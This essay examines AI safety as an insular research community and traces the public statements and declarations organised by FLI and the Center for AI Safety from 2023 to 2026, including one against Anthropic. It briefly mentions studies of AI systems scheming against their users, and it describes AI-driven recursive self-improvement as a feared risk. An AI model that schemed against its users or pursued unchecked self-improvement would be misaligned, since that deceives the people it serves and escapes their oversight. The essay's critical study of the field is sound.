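Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues at Princeton studied AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and its own ways of producing knowledge. They looked at four activities that sustain it: online forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. A student might read about the danger on a forum, get career advice from people worried about the same danger, win a prize judged by them, and then write papers for them to read. Each step can be honest and useful, but the student could go through all of them without anyone outside the community checking its basic assumptions.

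Transformer, whose own main funder is Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), reports that researchers publish on LessWrong and on the more selective AI Alignment Forum, where new members must first win existing members' trust. Many depend on the same few donors, and they often live in the same cities and sometimes in the same houses. One group of scientists compares recent studies of AI systems scheming against their users to ape-language research 50 years ago, when researchers who hoped to find language were too ready to see it.

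The researchers have practical reasons for not publishing in the usual academic venues. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, points out that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which he compares to three years in other fields. Peer review in computer science is often poor, and some reviewers have ChatGPT do it for them. Academics had also ignored the subject for years, so it was impractical for its supporters to wait for their approval. But when Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they did not publish in these venues, one reason they gave was that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to.

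The field was young and had few outside readers, so a famous chemist or economist who was free to say that a paper was wrong could have provided some of the missing scrutiny. But the Cambridge founders recruited their board mainly to make the subject look respectable, and an adviser who publicly attacked the field's research would have undermined that.

Hinton and Bengio built their careers in mainstream academic AI, so their alarm shows that people outside the existential-risk community can reach similar conclusions. But someone can agree that AI may be dangerous without having checked a particular experiment on scheming or a forecast of when machines will overtake people. Checking such work requires reviewers who know the methods and have nothing to lose if the results are unwelcome.

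## Have signed statements taken over the advisory board's role?

By July 2026 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had taken its advisers off its website, but it was still collecting famous names through public texts that others could endorse. It organised three about AI between March 2023 and March 2026, the last of them *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). Dan Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety organised two more. The second was *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signatories accuse the AI company Anthropic of using an undeserved reputation for safety. Signed texts now lend organisations most of the reputation that advisory boards lent them in 2014. They don't replace the advice or money that advisers gave, but few advisers gave much of either.

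| Date | Text | Organiser | Demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Pause letter | FLI | Stop training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months |
| May 2023 | One-sentence statement | Center for AI Safety | Treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority |
| October 2025 | Superintelligence statement | FLI | Prohibit the development of superintelligence |
| March 2026 | *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* | FLI and partners | Adopt 33 principles to keep people in charge of AI |
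| November 2026 | *The MisAnthropic Statement* | Center for AI Safety | Reject Anthropic's "reckless attempt to amass power" |

### A seat and a signature

Advisers lend their names to an organisation without necessarily endorsing anything it publishes, while signatories endorse one text and need not support the organisation behind it. The geneticist George Church has done both, as an adviser to FLI and the Cambridge centre and as one of the 92 people named on the website of *The MisAnthropic Statement*. His advisory roles did not show what he thought of Anthropic.

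Signatures are also much faster to collect. The Cambridge founders took more than two years to assemble their first 14 known advisers. The statement against Anthropic went online on a Wednesday, and about 430 people had signed it by the following evening (Frank 2026, *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart*). The organisers must have approached the best-known people beforehand, because FLI was already naming several of them on the first day. But signing takes little effort, since the web form requires only a name and an email address, which the organisers check by sending a message.

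An adviser can leave by resigning or no longer answering emails, but a signatory who asks the organiser to delete their name may find that newspapers have already printed it. An adviser can also threaten to resign over a future decision, whereas a signatory's best chance to change anything is before publication, by refusing to sign until the organiser alters the wording.

Neither an adviser nor a signatory can bind the organisation. A signatory can at least expect the organiser to keep to the agreed text, since that text is all the signatory has accepted. But on 18 November 2026, the day the statement against Anthropic appeared, the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) quoted the words "We must curb Anthropic's political influence" from it. Those words are not in the version on the statement's website. The institute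 may have copied them from an earlier draft.

### The two texts of 2023

FLI's pause letter asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and none of the leading companies did. Its signatories included Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio. Campos and Schiff list the letter, Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google and the Center for AI Safety's statement as three events that kept AI risk in the news for months.

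Some of the strongest criticism came from AI ethics researchers, who objected to the letter's emphasis on extinction. One of them was Timnit Gebru, whom Google had pushed out after asking her not to publish a paper on the problems of large language models. Some people in her field also complained that Hinton had not reacted the same way when that happened. Campos and Schiff find it odd that the AI safety movement had such close ties to the companies, its "natural enemies", and such poor relations with AI ethics, its natural ally.

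The Center for AI Safety's 22-word *Statement on AI Risk* came two months later. It puts the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The centre said that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts shared this concern. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that everyone else does.

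The purpose of the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement was very close to Huw Price's idea of a reputational counterweight, and a long list of signatures suits that purpose better than an advisory board. A scientist who was privately worried in 2014 could see that Hawking was worried too, but could not tell how many colleagues in AI research agreed. The 2023 list began with Hinton and Bengio and included hundreds of professors and company researchers. The Center labelled most signatories either "AI Scientists" or "Other Notable Figures", so readers could see who was speaking about their own field. It listed Martin Rees as a notable figure and Max Tegmark, who was a cosmologist when he founded FLI, as an AI scientist.

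At least three people from FLI's old list of advisers signed: Rees, Stuart Russell and the economist Erik Brynjolfsson. Four of FLI's five founders and its largest donor, Vitalik Buterin, also signed. But Campos and Schiff attribute much of the news coverage to the signatures of nearly all the chief executives of the leading AI firms. It was surprising to hear a chief executive say that the industry's product might kill everyone, and the warning was hard to dismiss as the opinion of an ill-informed outsider.

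The executives could sign the statement because it required nothing of them. It did not mention a pause, a law or a company. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed it and went on building more powerful systems. The statement was also consistent with the view that careful companies should build AI before careless ones do.

### Broadcasters, unions and churches

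FLI asked for much more in October 2025, when its superintelligence statement called for a prohibition until there was broad scientific agreement that such AI could be built safely and strong public support for building it. According to a later FLI press release, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026), the statement's first signatories included Hinton, Bengio and five Nobel laureates. But they also included Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. The conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, the actor Stephen Fry and the former Irish president Mary Robinson signed too.

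Unlike scientists, Bannon and Rice have no technical knowledge of superintelligence, but they disagree about so much that readers could not easily dismiss the demand as partisan. FLI published a poll with the statement to show that Americans did not want superintelligence either. The companies carried on regardless, and FLI notes that before Anthropic's shares went on sale a year later, the company told investors it might "imminently" reach its own threshold for AI dramatically accelerating progress.

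In March 2026 FLI brought in organisations as well as individuals. Its partners wrote *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* at several workshops and met in New Orleans to ratify it. This took far more work than signing a web form, and probably gave the partners more say over FLI's public position than most of its scientific advisers ever had. The declaration's principles fall under five themes, from keeping humans in charge to making companies accountable. They include labels that show whether someone is dealing with a bot, no legal personhood for AI, and criminal liability for executives responsible for certain serious harms.

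The declaration's website shows the logos of 42 organisations. They include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main American federation of unions. They also include the Congress of Christian Leaders, the G20 Interfaith Forum Association, the conservative Institute for Family Studies and the Progressive Democrats of America. Hardin also lists Bannon, Rice, Beck, the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader and the president of the National Association of Evangelicals as individual supporters. Bengio and Russell appear after them among the "AI thought leaders".

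These partners had their own reasons to object to AI, and extinction was seldom the main one. In the press release, FLI's president, Anthony Aguirre, spoke about harm to children, lost jobs and the power of a few billionaires. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies accused Silicon Valley and the federal government of a "transhumanist project to supplant the human person". Transhumanists had founded the first organisations to warn about AI, but by 2026 one of those organisations' successors was publishing criticism of transhumanism.

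FLI's main evidence of a favourable response was another poll, in which 83 per cent of Americans agreed that humanity must remain in control of AI. Few people would be likely to disagree, and the figure does not show what supporters would give up for the principle, such as cheaper services or a lead over China. FLI was also spending up to $8 million on advertising in five states, so it evidently did not expect public opinion to turn into political pressure by itself.

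### A statement against one company

The Center for AI Safety's second statement appeared on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. Constantin's *Not a safe AI company* (2026) identifies the centre as the organiser, and the statement's contact addresses belong to the centre. However, the centre writes in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it "joined a rare coalition" in signing, which makes the coalition look a little more spontaneous than it was.

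The signatories' main complaint is about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. They say that Anthropic warns of the danger "yet races to build it first". They also accuse it of weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for regulation that serves its own interests. They mention that Anthropic's rivals are racing too, but say that only Anthropic presents itself as an AI safety company.

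Hendrycks told reporters that people in the coalition "disagree on almost everything", and their explanations support this:

- Tegmark called Anthropic "the most guilty" of the AI companies and told investors to think of the risk to their families.
- Aguirre wanted it to stop pursuing recursive self-improvement at once and push for a law to make its competitors stop as well.
- Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, posting as So8res (2026), in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, was unsure whether building a dangerous technology more safely than one's competitors was wrong. But he was confident that anyone who did so had to try everything possible to end the race.
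- Guillaume Verdon, better known online as Beff Jezos, founded a movement that wants people to build AI as fast as possible. He presumably had no objection to the speed, and may have signed because of the warning about concentrated power.

A reader who sees Verdon's name next to Tegmark's can conclude that Anthropic's position is widely disliked, but not that the two men agree on what should be done about it.

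Like FLI's advisory board, the list includes eminent professors. They make up about half of the 92 people named on the website, and a dozen are mathematicians, including three winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. The physicist Sheldon Glashow and the economist Oliver Hart are Nobel laureates. Most of these people know little about AI companies, just as the physicists on FLI's advisory board knew little about AI. Their lack of expertise matters less here than it did for predictions of extinction, because readers can check parts of the accusation for themselves.

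The best-documented part concerns the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's published rules for handling more capable models. The Center for AI Safety says that in February 2026 the company dropped its commitments to pause on its own if a system was too dangerous, as Constantin reports. The Future of Life Institute adds that Anthropic, in its share prospectus, describes its AI model Claude as writing over 90 per cent of the company's code. Whether this makes Anthropic "not a safe AI company" is a matter of judgement, since someone could accept these facts but reject that conclusion if they believe a rival would otherwise take the lead and behave worse.

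Amodei made a similar defence on 19 November, though Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*, does not present it as an answer to the signatories. He called the conflict between safety and progress one of the "central tensions at the heart of the company". He compared the gain from AI to being able to drive at 200 miles an hour instead of 60, and said Anthropic was choosing to drive at about 90 and use the rest of the gain to build its models properly. This addresses the charge of racing, but not the change to the company's pledges.

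In October Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, had already replied to complaints about the company's lobbying by defending a leaked draft of a federal AI safety bill. He said that Anthropic had turned its published proposals into legal language for a few congressional offices, and that the draft left out some measures the company would eventually like. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes this defence and rejects it, arguing that a company that circulates a bill is asking for what is in it.

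The statement does not seem to have deterred investors. Anthropic ended its first day of trading with a market value of $1.75 trillion, after what Huamani describes as the biggest public share offering ever. The price might have been higher without the statement, but there is no obvious sign of that.

### Who did not sign

Hinton, Bengio and Russell all signed the May 2023 statement, but none of them is among the 92 people named in November 2026. Church is the only one of the 92 who was on FLI's 2024 list of advisers. Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first funding round, is not named either, though his FLI co-founders Tegmark and Aguirre are. Any of the people missing may have disagreed with the text, signed too late to appear, or never received an invitation.

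Another possibility is that some people and groups agreed with the statement but feared losing friends or funding. Campos and Schiff had warned that close ties between AI companies and the people trying to prevent harm might stop the movement's main organisations from funding work that seemed too hostile to the industry. They compare this to environmental activists being close friends with oil executives. In May 2023, Hendrycks and at least four of Anthropic's seven founders had signed the same sentence.

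If groups did stay away for this reason, the list understates how many people agree with the statement. Anthropic would also be getting some protection from criticism without anyone there having to ask for it. But an organiser has an interest in believing that people who refused secretly agreed. Better evidence would come from the groups themselves, especially if they could name a specific grant or relationship they had feared losing.

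All 92 signatories are individuals, which fits this explanation but does not prove it. A tenured professor risks little by criticising a company, while the director of a small charity may have to think about next year's budget. The heads of several campaign groups signed anyway, including those of ControlAI and PauseAI. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused both it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". His warning is stronger evidence of sincere alarm than most of the signatures, because he gave up his job.

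### An elite movement with more allies

Soon after the first two statements, Campos and Schiff contrasted the AI safety movement with mass movements such as those for animal welfare and the climate. Campaigners for those causes described them early on as social problems, so ordinary people could help by eating less meat, recycling or joining a protest. The founders of AI safety treated AI mainly as a technical problem, which left little for anyone but researchers to do. Their movement had few members who would join a walkout or call a politician, and it relied on a handful of rich donors, so it was highly vulnerable when one of them, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, was disgraced.

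The 2026 texts changed how the movement described the problem and who its allies were. Jobs, children and corporate power are social problems, and a teachers' union can reach many people who would never read a paper on alignment. Relations with people in AI ethics also improved. Meredith Whittaker of the Signal Foundation, a prominent critic of the technology industry, endorsed the declaration, and Rumman Chowdhury, who works on AI ethics, signed the statement against Anthropic. Émile Torres, who co-wrote the history of existential-risk research and now campaigns against transhumanism and longtermism, appears on the same list as Tegmark and Soares.

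The organisers changed much less. FLI and the Center for AI Safety arranged all five texts. Tegmark, Aguirre and Price, three of the founders from 2012 to 2014, signed the latest one. Aguirre also co-founded the Pro-Human AI Coalition, a separate body with more than 50 member organisations. FLI sits on the coalition's steering committee with the AI institute Mila and several philanthropic organisations, and the coalition's members include the Atlantic Council and an Oxford research group. These organisations are mostly made up of professionals rather than ordinary citizens. Union leaders can also endorse a declaration without asking their members, so even the teachers' federation's endorsement does not show that teachers care much about superintelligence.

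Campos and Schiff recommend, among other mass-movement tactics, the method of Henry Spira, an animal welfare campaigner with very little money. Spira threatened companies such as Revlon and McDonald's with hostile advertisements and demonstrations while talking regularly to their employees, and kept up the pressure until they made the specific changes he wanted. The statement against Anthropic resembles Spira's public pressure, since the organisers attacked the company's reputation just as it was selling shares. But the statement asks the public to reject Anthropic's ambitions and names nothing the company could do to satisfy the signatories. Aguirre made a more specific demand, but he made it in his own name.

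Radical campaigners can also help moderate ones, because a company may prefer to negotiate with people who ask for less. Researchers still dispute how often this works and when it backfires. It requires some people who will negotiate and others who will disrupt companies' work, and the movement now has more of both. Its new allies could eventually put pressure on companies in ways that a famous adviser cannot. Actors, for example, can refuse to work for a studio that replaces them with AI, although endorsing a declaration does not commit them to do so.
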